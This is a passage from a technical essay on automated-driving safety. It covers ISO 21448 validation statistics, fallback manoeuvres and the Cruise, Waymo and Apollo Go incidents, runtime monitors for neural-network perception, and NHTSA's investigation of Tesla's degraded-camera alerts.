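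Work on end-to-end learning has continued despite the advice against it. *When and How Severely* (2026) applies ISO 21448 to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and text into driving behaviour.

### Measured state and inferred state

The minibus door in the earlier example relied on wheel speed, which is a measured state. An engineer can list the sensor's possible faults part by part. A wire can break or short, a tooth on the ring can chip, electrical noise can add false pulses, or the output can freeze. Each fault leaves a pattern that a plausibility check can test for. Vehicle speed has to be inferred from wheel speed, and the inference fails when the wheels lock or spin, but it is a single formula whose assumptions fit on one page.

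Vehicle software has to infer that no pedestrian is ahead, because no sensor measures pedestrians directly. A camera measures light, and a network with millions of learned weights infers from that light whether a pedestrian is there. ISO describes the scene a vehicle perceives as an "incomplete, inaccurate, uncertain and potentially erroneous projection of ground truth".

An engineer can still list the wrong outputs. The network can miss a person, detect one who isn't there, put one in the wrong place or respond too late. This is what Salay and colleagues meant when they found no new types of failure. But the engineer can't list the circumstances in which the network will miss someone. If ten things affect detection, such as clothing, posture, lighting and what the person is carrying, and each has five variations, there are almost 10 million combinations, not counting influences nobody has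 thought of.

A broken wire usually gives a voltage outside the normal range, so the door software can mark the speed "unknown" and keep the door shut. A network that misses a pedestrian, however, gives the same output as it would for an empty road, "no pedestrian", so a gate that relies on it receives "true" when it should receive "unknown". Monitors that look for inputs unlike the training data (out-of-distribution detection) are meant to supply the missing "unknown", but they also rely on inference.

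Designers can reduce how much the software has to infer. In Tempe, the sensors detected an object for more than five seconds, but the software got its category and path wrong. A gate that checks for anything solid moving into the car's lane depends much less on classification than one that checks for a pedestrian, but it will also brake more often for harmless objects such as plastic bags.

### When is the unknown area small enough?

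Under ISO 21448, developers set an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of harm, and then a validation target for showing that they have met it. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) works through the standard's example of automatic emergency braking, in which the system must not brake without reason more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions.

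The mathematics is simple. If unwanted events happen independently at a constant rate *A* per kilometre, the chance of seeing none in *τ* kilometres is e<sup>−*Aτ*</sup>. Testers want a system that is worse than acceptable to pass with a probability of at most *α*, so they must drive without a single event for

*τ* = −ln(*α*) / *A*.

For *α* = 5 percent, −ln(*α*) is about 3, so if the acceptable rate is one event per million kilometres, the cars must cover 3 million kilometres without an event. If one occurs, the system fails the test. The testers cannot keep driving until the average looks better, because that would give a bad system extra chances to pass by luck. To allow one event, they must decide that in advance and drive about 4.7 million kilometres.

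The best argument for relying on such tests is that they don't require anyone to list the unknown scenarios. Cars that drive a representative sample of roads will meet strange situations about as often as customers will, so the total rate of events covers areas 2 and 3 together.

Testers can also shorten the test distance because most needless braking hurts nobody. Suppose another car is following closely in one case out of five, its driver fails to react in one in ten of those, and half of the resulting collisions cause injury. Only one needless braking event in 100 then causes injury, so the acceptable rate of needless braking is 100 times the acceptable rate of injury, and the test distance shrinks by the same factor.

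Splitting the hazardous behaviour itself is another option:

rate of missed pedestrians = rate at which pedestrians step out × chance of missing one who does.

Recordings from existing cars can supply the first number, and track tests can supply the second. If each estimate has 97.5 percent confidence, the product of the two has at least 95 percent confidence. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) similarly proposes dividing an overall criterion into measurable targets for each class of scenario.

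Showing by road testing that an automated vehicle is safe takes very long distances. If the public accepts one fatal crash per 100 million miles, which is close to the American average, testers would need to drive 300 million miles without one. That would take a hundred cars 60 years at 50,000 miles a year each. Betschinske and colleagues call such targets infeasible for higher levels of automation. They examined ten ways to reduce the test effort and found that all had substantial shortcomings or missing steps, and that none could fully replace road testing. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083, a document on automated driving, which suggests that Level 3 systems need about as much road testing as Level 2 systems. That amount is practical, but it's hard to see how the risk justifies it, since nobody supervises a Level 3 system.

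More seriously, the shortcuts give up the main advantage of random driving, which is that it can expose situations nobody anticipated. A track test includes only the pedestrians somebody thought of staging, so it doesn't measure the chance of missing those nobody imagined. Multiplying the failure rates of a camera and a radar assumes that they fail independently, which is doubtful in the situations that developers don't yet understand.

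The formula also assumes that the event rate stays constant. Developers retrain their networks, and Salay and colleagues point out that even a small change in the training set can rearrange a network's internal structure. Strictly speaking, each new version therefore needs its own test. Roads also change, and a sample from one city may represent another poorly.

Uber's record in Tempe shows that even a large amount of driving can prove little about safety. If each of the 50,000 trips covered the full 11.2-mile loop, the fleet had driven about 560,000 miles there. Had there been no fatal crash, that distance would have supported only the claim that fatal crashes happen less than once in 187,000 miles. The claim would also have applied only to the software together with its human operators, who stepped in when it made mistakes.

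Developers can therefore probably use driving statistics to judge whether the risk of needless emergency braking is acceptable, because these events are fairly frequent, mostly harmless and easy to count. Rare fatal errors require far more driving than developers can complete before release if they retrain the system every few months. Large fleets can cover the remaining distance after release, when ISO 21448 requires monitoring, but by then the public is sharing the road with a system whose safety is still being tested.

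No amount of driving can determine what rate is acceptable. ISO defines unreasonable risk in terms of society's moral concepts. *When and How Severely* accepts a learned driving model in a given scenario only if sensor noise stays below a limit and severe errors stay within a budget, but it leaves the level of risk acceptable for release out of scope. Somebody still has to choose that level, and the manufacturer has a commercial interest in the choice.

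## Automated driving and the fallback manoeuvre, from 2020

The Uber car in Tempe had a person in the driver's seat who could have taken over. In a robotaxi that seat is empty, and in a Level 3 car the driver may be watching a film. If the software in such a car switches itself off after a fault, the car keeps moving with nobody steering. At 100 km/h on a gentle motorway bend with a radius of 1 km, it leaves its lane in about 1.5 seconds.

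An automated car needs a fallback, which is what the driver or the automated system does when normal automated driving cannot continue. The car may have to keep driving with a fault until it reaches a minimal risk condition, usually a stop.

### Driving on with a broken part

Engineers duplicate the parts that the car needs to stop. A second brake unit can build pressure if the first fails. Two motors push the same steering rack, or one motor has two separate sets of windings. Two power supplies feed these parts, and a switch between them opens if one short-circuits, so that the short doesn't pull down the voltage of both. A second computer can take over from the first, perhaps with a much simpler program that only keeps the car in its lane and brakes.

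The connections between the duplicates determine which faults the car can survive. Suppose computer A can command only brake unit A, and computer B only brake unit B. If computer A and brake unit B both fail, the car can't brake, even though computer B and brake unit A still work. Letting each computer command both brake units solves that problem, but it could also let a fault spread from one side to the other.

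After the first failure, the car has no backup, so the risk depends on how long it keeps driving. Suppose each of two steering channels fails on average once in 100,000 hours, independently of the other. If one fails and the car needs five minutes to reach a parking place, the chance that the other fails on the way is less than one in a million. If the car first finishes an eight-hour shift, the chance is one in 12,500, nearly 100 times as high.

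Failures with a shared cause are a bigger worry, as they are with a throttle and its monitor. If 1 percent of each channel's failures also disable the other channel, the car loses all steering about once in 10 million hours, which is ten times as often as the usual ASIL D limit allows. Parking sooner after an ordinary fault does not reduce that rate.

Designers can add degraded modes, such as a lower top speed, between normal driving and a stop. To choose a mode, the software needs an up-to-date record of what still works. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (Schubert, Loba and colleagues, 2026) cites the robotaxi company Zoox, whose "robot monitor" is meant to assess the health of the whole vehicle and coordinate its redundant parts.

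Perception can have degraded modes too. *Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which several different AI models detect objects at the same time. The system drops any model whose output deviates too far from the rest. If the scene contains objects unlike the training data, it switches to a program without AI, which groups lidar points and fits simple shapes to them, such as rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians. The system stops the vehicle only as a last resort. The program without AI needs a working lidar, so it cannot help if the lidar fails.

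### The activation gate in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, which dates from June 2020, covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads. The trade magazine ITS International described it as the first binding international regulation on Level 3 automation. The original version allowed speeds of up to 60 km/h, enough for traffic jams. An amended version, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h.

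Under the amended text, the system may become active only if the driver deliberately switches it on and all of these conditions hold:

- The driver is in the driver's seat with the seat belt fastened.
- The driver is available to take over.
- No failure affects the system's safe operation or its functions.
- The recorder that stores interactions between the driver and the system is working.
- The environment and the road infrastructure allow the system to operate.
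- The system's self-check has given a positive result.
- The road bans pedestrians and cyclists, and a physical barrier separates traffic in opposite directions.

A switch can detect whether the seat belt is fastened, but the system has to infer whether the driver is available. It must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two signs, such as blinking, a conscious head movement or use of a control, have each indicated in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available.

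The self-check requires positive evidence that the sensors work. In the regulation's example, they must have detected something at the full range the manufacturer declares at least once since the car started. A dirty sensor with only half that range might produce no error message, but it would fail this test.

The recorder helps establish, after a crash, whether the driver or the system was in control. The car would drive just as well if the recorder failed.

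When a condition stops holding while the car is moving, the system must immediately ask the driver to take over (a "transition demand" in the regulation) and keep driving in the meantime. It can't simply withdraw permission, as a door gate would, so if heavy rain sets in, the car may have to drive through it for ten seconds or more. Manufacturers therefore have to block activation well before the weather reaches the worst the system can handle.

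Switching the system off also has conditions. The off switch needs protection against unintended use, such as requiring a double press, so that a driver who touches it by accident does not end up in charge of a car at 130 km/h. The system must also ensure that the driver has control of the steering when it is switched off.

### From the demand to the standstill

The system must issue a transition demand as soon as it detects a failure or an unplanned event, such as roadworks or missing lane markings. For a planned event, such as the motorway exit on the route, it must issue the demand early enough for the car to stop before that point if the driver doesn't respond.

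| Time | What the system does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning, adds a sound or vibration, and suspends films and other distractions on the car's screens |
| By 4 seconds | Escalates the warning, including vibration or another signal the driver can feel if the car is moving |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the minimal risk manoeuvre and the hazard lights if the driver has not taken over |
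| During the manoeuvre | Slows the car to a standstill, aiming for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 m/s² |
| After the stop | Switches itself off, leaves the hazard lights on and does not move the car again without manual input |

The driver can't reactivate the system after such a manoeuvre until the next time the car starts.

At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking to a stop at 4 m/s². If it holds its speed during the demand, the system must therefore warn the driver at least 524 metres before a planned exit. At 60 km/h, about 200 metres is enough.

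If the driver faints, the manoeuvre can start much later. The last signs that the driver is available may remain valid for 30 seconds. The system may then sound a warning for up to 15 seconds before it demands that the driver take over, and that demand lasts at least 10 seconds. The car may therefore drive for 55 seconds or more, about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it begins to stop, which is tolerable only because the system is still working properly.

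After a rare, severe failure, such as the loss of an essential control unit or the power supply, the system may start the manoeuvre at once and brake harder. It may no longer be able to meet all its requirements in this state, so the regulation requires only that it aim to enable a safe handover. A single failed sensor doesn't count as severe unless something else makes it dangerous. In effect, the car must be fail-operational after ordinary faults for at least ten seconds plus the time it takes to stop.

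Where the car stops depends on its equipment. A system limited to 60 km/h may stop in its own lane. A system that operates at higher speeds must be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre and must choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, such as a hard shoulder.

### The Cruise crash

A robotaxi has no driver to give the manual input that Regulation 157 requires before a stopped car moves again, so the software or a remote worker has to decide whether it should move. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, had left one such decision to its software, which made the wrong choice in San Francisco on 2 October 2023.

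Exponent, the consultancy that had earlier analysed Toyota's warranty claims, reconstructed the crash as part of an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, another car hit a woman in the next lane, one car length ahead, and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi's sensors detected that collision, and the robotaxi slowed slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident.

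The robotaxi stopped. Fortune (2024) reported that its software then classified the collision as a side impact and began to pull over with the woman pinned beneath the car. The car dragged her 20 feet (6 metres), reaching a little over 7 mph (about 12 km/h). She was severely injured but survived.

The fallback rule of pulling over was reasonable for the minor side impact that the software had inferred, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. But Exponent found that the system had failed to detect where the woman was, and was wrong about which part of the car had hit her and where the car was.

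The rule still asked for too little certainty. Let *p* be the chance that someone is under the car or in its way, *D* the harm from driving over that person, and *W* the expected harm from waiting in the lane. Pulling over is better only if

*p* × *D* < *W*.

If *D* is 1,000 times *W*, the software should move the car only when the estimated probability that the way is clear is above 99.9 percent. It is hard to see how the estimate could have been that high when the sensors had just detected another car hitting a pedestrian, the software had then recorded a collision of its own, and it had no location for her. In the terms used for the minibus door, the condition "nobody under or near the car" was unknown, so the car should have stayed where it was until a person had looked.

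Cruise recalled the collision detection subsystem in its driverless software because a car could pull over after a collision when it should have remained stationary, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers 950 units and estimates that all of them had the defect. Cruise had already paused its driverless fleet on 26 October. To fix the defect, the company sent an over-the-air software update to all its supervised test cars, according to NHTSA.

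The pullover was also the part of the crash that Cruise failed to explain to the authorities. According to a summary Cruise published, its staff played, or tried to play, a video that showed the dragging, but did not mention the dragging aloud. Quinn Emanuel found no proof that they intended to mislead regulators. Without the pullover, the record would have shown a robotaxi that hit someone it could hardly have avoided and then stopped as it should.

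### The San Francisco power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, and traffic lights went out across much of the city. Waymo's robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car stops and sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it should go.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. But the outage also caused a spike in confirmation requests, and the backlog left cars waiting in already congested streets.

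City officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes (Frances Wang, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, 2026). The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's page *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* refers to over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. That is probably a count of stoppages too, since Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the city (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

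People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. SFCTA also reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the outage.

A small shortage of remote workers can cause long delays. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, most cars wait only briefly. At 50 a minute, the backlog grows by ten every minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits seven and a half minutes. Stopped cars also hold up other cars, which may then need help too.

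These numbers are invented, because Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote workers it has for each car. It is also unclear how much the loss of mobile networks contributed. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggests several possible causes, including lost connections and poor handling of the queue. He also noticed robotaxis blocking one another, so the order in which workers free the cars can matter as much as how fast they work.

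Asking remote workers for help works as a fallback when one car in a thousand needs it, because workers are free to respond. But a power cut makes many cars need help at once. The cars all depend on the same workers, just as both pedal sensors in an electronic throttle depended on the same converter, so a fallback that looks reliable in tests of single cars can fail across a whole fleet.

Waymo paused its service during the outage and instructed its cars to pull over and park. It has since changed the software so that the company can notify the whole fleet of a regional outage, and the cars can then cross junctions with unlit traffic lights without sending a request first. Waymo also says it has improved hotline staff training and now ranks problems by urgency.

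The software change removes the bottleneck, but it also removes a human check. The 7,000 crossings are evidence that the cars handle dark signals well, though a remote worker had presumably confirmed some of them. A false outage message would now reach every car, so each car should still use its cameras to check that the signal ahead is dark.

### A hundred stopped cars in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, robotaxis from Apollo Go, a service of the Chinese company Baidu, stopped on roads across Wuhan. Zhang's *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (2026) reports that the traffic police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m. and gave "system failure" as the preliminary cause. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* reports that a police officer said at least 100 robotaxis had stopped and that, according to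 local media, some passengers spent nearly two hours inside. The doors worked, but some passengers were afraid to step out into heavy traffic.

Police reported no injuries, although videos showed that other vehicles had rear-ended some of the robotaxis. One passenger, stuck on an elevated ring road, told Zhen Wang that his car moved off the main carriageway only after the in-car emergency system responded (*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, 2026). The wheels, brakes and steering of that car had therefore still worked while it stood in a live lane.

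Accounts of the cause conflict. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the link between the cars and Baidu's central system had probably failed. A July commentary, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), also gives a lost connection as the cause and says it triggered the cars' "minimal risk strategy" of stopping where they were.

NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, which cites Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a different preliminary finding, that Baidu engineers ordered moving cars to stop in place, without permission, to collect data. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reports that Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes by September.

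The two explanations call for different fixes. If the connection failed, the cars needed a fallback that could take them to the roadside without outside help. If engineers sent the order, the cars needed a check on remote commands that would make them stop at the next suitable place, except in an emergency. In either case, nothing prevented the cars from stopping in a traffic lane.

China's government paused new permits for driverless cars, according to Bloomberg's sources, and told companies to inspect their own systems. Apollo Go's Wuhan service stayed closed for about four months and reopened in August in some outlying districts. A draft mandatory national standard, completed in June, would require an automated driving system to handle the situation with its onboard equipment when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails.

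### When a stop is the safe default

Stopping removes the energy a car would bring to a collision, which grows with the square of its speed. It also needs less working equipment than any other manoeuvre, which matters when software can't tell how much is broken. In San Francisco, a car that waited at a dark junction it had misread mostly caused delay, but driving through could have killed someone. Industry insiders quoted by FintecDaily defend the Wuhan stoppage on these grounds, as a deliberate strategy to keep people safe. The Cruise crash would have been much less serious if the car had stayed where it first stopped.

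But a stop moves some of the risk to other people. A driver doing 80 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 75 metres to stop. If a robotaxi has stopped in the lane beyond a bend and the driver first sees it from 50 metres away, they will hit it unless they can swerve. The longer the robotaxi stands there, the more drivers have to avoid it. Its passengers must choose between staying in a car that others may hit and walking through traffic. The stop can also harm people nowhere near the car, as with the delayed ambulance.

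The harm from stopped cars also grows faster than their number. Traffic can get round one stopped car, but several can block a junction and trap the vehicles sent to clear it. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety, said of fleets that stop and ask for help when uncertain, "If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem" (Mexico Business News, *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*).

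Stopping is therefore a good default for the first few seconds but a poor one for the next hour. Whether the car should then move depends on which information is missing or wrong, so a single rule for all uncertainty would fail in one of the following two cases. The Cruise software had an incorrect model of the space directly under and around the car, and any manoeuvre would have passed through that space, so the car should have stayed where it was. If the Wuhan cars had only lost contact with a data centre, they could still have used their sensors to reach the roadside.

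Smith wants the definition of a minimal risk condition to include a minimum standard, so that pausing in an active lane where a human driver would not stop no longer qualifies. He argues that a system that waits there for remote help may belong at Level 3, because it relies on a person to resolve the situation. This standard is stricter than it may seem, because a car with a serious fault sometimes has nowhere better to stop. It would have to allow for such cases without excusing a car that stops in the same place without a fault.

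Regulators can't apply such a test without data on where cars stop. SAE's *ADS* (2026) commented on the draft UN rules for automated driving that preceded UN Regulation 185, and pointed out that the draft did not define an unsafe stopping place. Manufacturers would have had to report a car that failed to reach a minimal risk condition when it needed one, but not a car that reached it in an unsafe place. A robotaxi that stopped in the middle of an elevated ring road could therefore have counted as a success.

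## Runtime monitors for learned perception, 2017 to 2026

A robotaxi can pull over after a brake unit fails because the unit's electronics report the failure. When a neural network misses a pedestrian, nothing reports an error, so the fallback doesn't start. Engineers try to fill this gap with runtime monitors, which check another component during operation and trigger a response when they classify its output as unsafe or unreliable.

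AUTOSAR's plausibility checks are little help with an output like "no pedestrian". The E-Gas monitor checks torque by calculating it a second, simpler way. But computer vision has no straightforward alternative to neural networks, as Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Most monitors for learned perception therefore also rely on statistics. They use training data to establish what is normal and raise an alarm when something departs from it. One of the simplest, a threshold on the network's confidence score, dates from 2017.

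### What a monitor can watch

Some monitors check the camera image before the perception network processes it. A simple one measures properties such as brightness and colour saturation and compares them with those of the training images. A more elaborate one uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them. It rebuilds familiar kinds of image well, so a large difference between the original and the copy suggests that the scene contains something new. Engineers call this out-of-distribution detection. It doesn't reliably show whether the perception network's output is wrong, because that network may detect a pedestrian in strange light but miss one in a scene much like thousands in its training set.

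Other monitors use the network's internal activity. As the network processes an image, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Engineers can record the lists from a late layer whenever the network is right, sort them into groups, and store the highest and lowest values in each group. During operation, the monitor raises an alarm if a detection's numbers fall outside all of these ranges, or "boxes". But wrong detections can fall inside a box, and the monitor can't catch a missed pedestrian because there is no detection to check.

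The network's own uncertainty estimate is easier to obtain, since most detectors attach a confidence score to each object, but these scores are often high even when the detection is wrong. Engineers can get a better estimate by running several networks, or one network several times with random parts switched off, and measuring how much the outputs vary. This takes more computing power, and networks trained on the same images can make the same mistake. If none of those images showed a person lying in the road, every network may fail to detect one.

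Comparing a camera with a lidar avoids some of these shared mistakes. A photograph of a car may fool the camera's network, but the lidar measures a flat surface. Thick fog can still degrade both. When the two sensors disagree, the comparison alone doesn't show which is right, as with the speed and gear signals in the minibus.

A monitor can also check consistency over time, because real objects don't vanish or turn into something else. By 4.2 seconds before the impact in Tempe, Uber's software had changed its classification of the woman twice. A monitor that counted such changes could have raised an alarm then, leaving much more time to brake. But this check can't catch a person the network never detects, because the network's output is consistent if it shows an empty road for every image.

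### Three monitors on a landing aircraft

Dario and colleagues tested three of these ideas together, on aircraft rather than cars. Their network finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways.

One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the limits of a normal approach. Another compared four properties of the image, including brightness, with the training images. The last used boxes around the network's internal values. The results, per 1,000 images, were:

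| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Position and angle | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Image properties | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Internal activity | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Together the monitors caught nearly half the errors. Their combined gain was almost the sum of their individual gains, so they were catching mostly different errors. But they also rejected 311 correct outputs. Of the 408 images they rejected, 24 percent contained errors, compared with the 20 percent expected from rejecting images at random. Of the 592 they accepted, 18 percent contained errors. The internal-activity monitor was the most selective, with errors in 38 percent of the images it rejected.

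This comparison is a little unfair to the position monitor, which should reject an aircraft outside the normal approach even if the network happens to detect the runway. The test also overstates the error rate, because it counted a detection as wrong unless it closely overlapped the true runway. Even so, Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors like these reject too many good outputs for safety-critical use.

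The team then added blur, fog, noise and excess brightness to the test images. With medium noise, the network was wrong on 60 percent of images. The image-properties monitor caught every error, but only by rejecting every image, including the 40 percent the network got right. That may be acceptable if the noise comes from a broken camera, but a car in light fog would keep losing its automated driving needlessly.

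The same monitor did badly on images with a medium level of "frosted" blur, which look as if seen through frosted glass. The network was wrong on 39 percent of these images, and the monitor caught only about 6 in every 39 errors. Presumably the blur left brightness and the other measured properties close to normal. The internal-activity monitor did no better on these images, and with the heaviest noise it caught only about one error in 17.

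### A poster and a person lying in the road

Aslam and colleagues, whose system switches between AI models and a simpler lidar program, tried two monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park. One compared the objects that a camera network and a lidar network detected. It checked only a "safe zone" around the car, because comparing every object would have caused frequent alarms over distant or harmless ones. The zone's size depends on speed, steering angle and braking distance.

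For the test, the team stuck a picture of a car on a box and put it in the ID.3's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, while the lidar network didn't report a vehicle. When the box entered the safe zone, the monitor detected the disagreement and triggered an emergency stop. Stopping was the cautious choice because two networks can't settle a disagreement by majority vote, and it was also correct because the box was a real obstacle.

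The other monitor checked the camera image for anomalies. When a person lay down in front of the car, a posture missing from the training data, the monitor raised an alarm and stopped the car. The team retrained the camera network with the recorded images and repeated the test. This time the network recognised the person, and the monitor raised no alarm.

The system should improve this way, but once the monitor classifies a person lying in the road as familiar, braking for that person depends on the ordinary driving software rather than the monitor. Repeating the scene that supplied the new training images also shows little about how the network would handle a different person on a different road.

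Aslam and colleagues demonstrated each monitor separately and reported no detection or false-alarm rates. They had not yet tested the automatic switch to the lidar program, which a car would need to keep driving safely after an alarm.

### The false-alarm sum

If a monitor wrongly rejects 1 percent of the images from a camera that delivers ten a second, it raises 360 false alarms an hour, or one every ten seconds. Drivers would not tolerate that rate, and a robotaxi that stopped at each alarm could not operate.

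The obvious remedy is to act only after three alarms in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three together is 0.01³, or one in a million. This gives

36,000 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.04 false alarms an hour,

or about one every 28 hours.

A filter like this works well against random electrical noise on a pedal signal, where one bad reading doesn't make the next more likely. But consecutive camera images show almost the same scene, so if low sun causes a false alarm in one image, it will probably cause another a tenth of a second later.

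If each false alarm has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another in the next image, the 360 false alarms come in about 36 runs averaging ten images each. Because 81 percent of these runs last at least three images, the filter lets through about 29 of them an hour, roughly 800 times the number calculated for independent errors.

The filter also delays real alarms. Even a perfect monitor must wait for two more images, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car at 100 km/h covers 5.6 metres. A monitor with an independent 50 percent chance of catching each bad image needs 14 images on average to get three alarms in a row, and the car travels nearly 40 metres in that time.

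Most alarms may be false even when the monitor is fairly good. If perception fails in one image in 10,000, and the monitor catches 90 percent of those failures but also raises an alarm on 1 percent of the other images, fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. A driver who learns this from experience will start to ignore the warnings.

### How often a network fails in fog

A monitor can identify the situation, such as fog at dusk, instead of judging single images, and then use what engineers know about the network's performance in that situation. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) estimate that performance separately for each combination of conditions. They trained an object detector on a large set of driving images and counted how many people it found in the 10,000 images reserved for validation.

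| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

The overall figure barely reflects the collapse in fog because foggy images are so rare. A distant, half-hidden person counts the same as one standing right in front of the car, and a moving car gets many images of the same person, so a 65 percent rate doesn't mean the car would hit a third of the people in its path.

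With *r* people found and *s* missed, the estimate is

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2).

The additions count as one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. They barely change an estimate based on thousands of observations, but they keep an estimate based on only a few from being extreme. For example, the set contained a single truck in fog at night, and the network missed it. A plain average would put the chance of detecting such a truck at zero. The formula puts it at one in three, and the method marks that estimate as highly uncertain.

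For people in fog at dawn or dusk, the formula gives 6/24, or 25 percent. Under the same assumptions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 44 percent. Even that range may be too narrow, because several of the 22 people could have appeared in the same image and been missed for the same reason. Herd and colleagues acknowledge that failures may cluster in ways the chosen conditions don't capture, such as among people wearing dark clothing at night.

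An engineer could still use the result to block automated driving in fog until more tests narrow the range. But this works only if the car can detect fog. When Herd and colleagues deliberately labeled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose, making the network look safer in fog than it was. The estimates can also go out of date as the network's performance changes, and they cannot cover conditions that nobody thought to include.

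### Tesla's degraded cameras

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver assistance system that perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced software to detect when poor visibility had degraded the cameras' performance. NHTSA is investigating whether this software works.

The investigation began in October 2024, after four reported crashes. NHTSA's original notice described the suspected problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles. By then, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) had narrowed the alleged defect to a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver, which is the function of a runtime monitor.

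The agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the software had failed to detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or had alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records contained further crashes of this kind, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert at the last moment is almost useless. A driver at 110 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 124 metres to stop, so the alert must come at least four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. A supervising driver should be watching the road anyway, but glare that blinds a camera may not bother the driver, who then has no sign that the camera has stopped working properly.

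Tesla reported the fatal crash in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. Tesla's own analysis was that the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that Tesla's reports are incomplete, because limits in the company's data and labelling prevented it from identifying all the relevant crashes. The agency planned to examine six more incidents.

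In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, NHTSA asks Tesla for figures including the numbers of correct and false alarms, the thresholds, and the time from when the view is first obscured to the alert. NHTSA also asks which changes Tesla made to reduce false braking and slowdowns in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the software to miss more real cases.

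According to the same letter, a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert makes false alarms less annoying, but it also makes a driver more likely to miss a real one. NHTSA wants to know what testing supported the change.

Tesla had until 12 August to respond. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars*, published after another Tesla crash in October, still describes the case as an engineering analysis. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* says this is often the last step before a recall. So far NHTSA has expressed concerns but has not determined that the cars have a defect. Nine crashes also cannot show how often the monitor fails, because there is no crash to investigate when it warns the driver in time.

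The crashes do illustrate the weakness of using cameras to check cameras. If glare hides a car, the same glare can remove the evidence that anything is missing. Radar would provide separate evidence, since fog and glare hardly affect it. In a post quoted by Jalopnik, Elon Musk justified switching radar off by saying that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. A second sensor does create disagreements that the software must resolve, but in fog a disagreement may be the only sign that the camera has missed something.

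NHTSA has asked Tesla for all the material behind an internal document called "Radar Saves Us". The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers concluded. In April 2025, Tesla said it had developed a direct photon-counting method that eliminates the effect of glare. NHTSA has also asked for the tests behind that claim.

### From a test score to a safer vehicle

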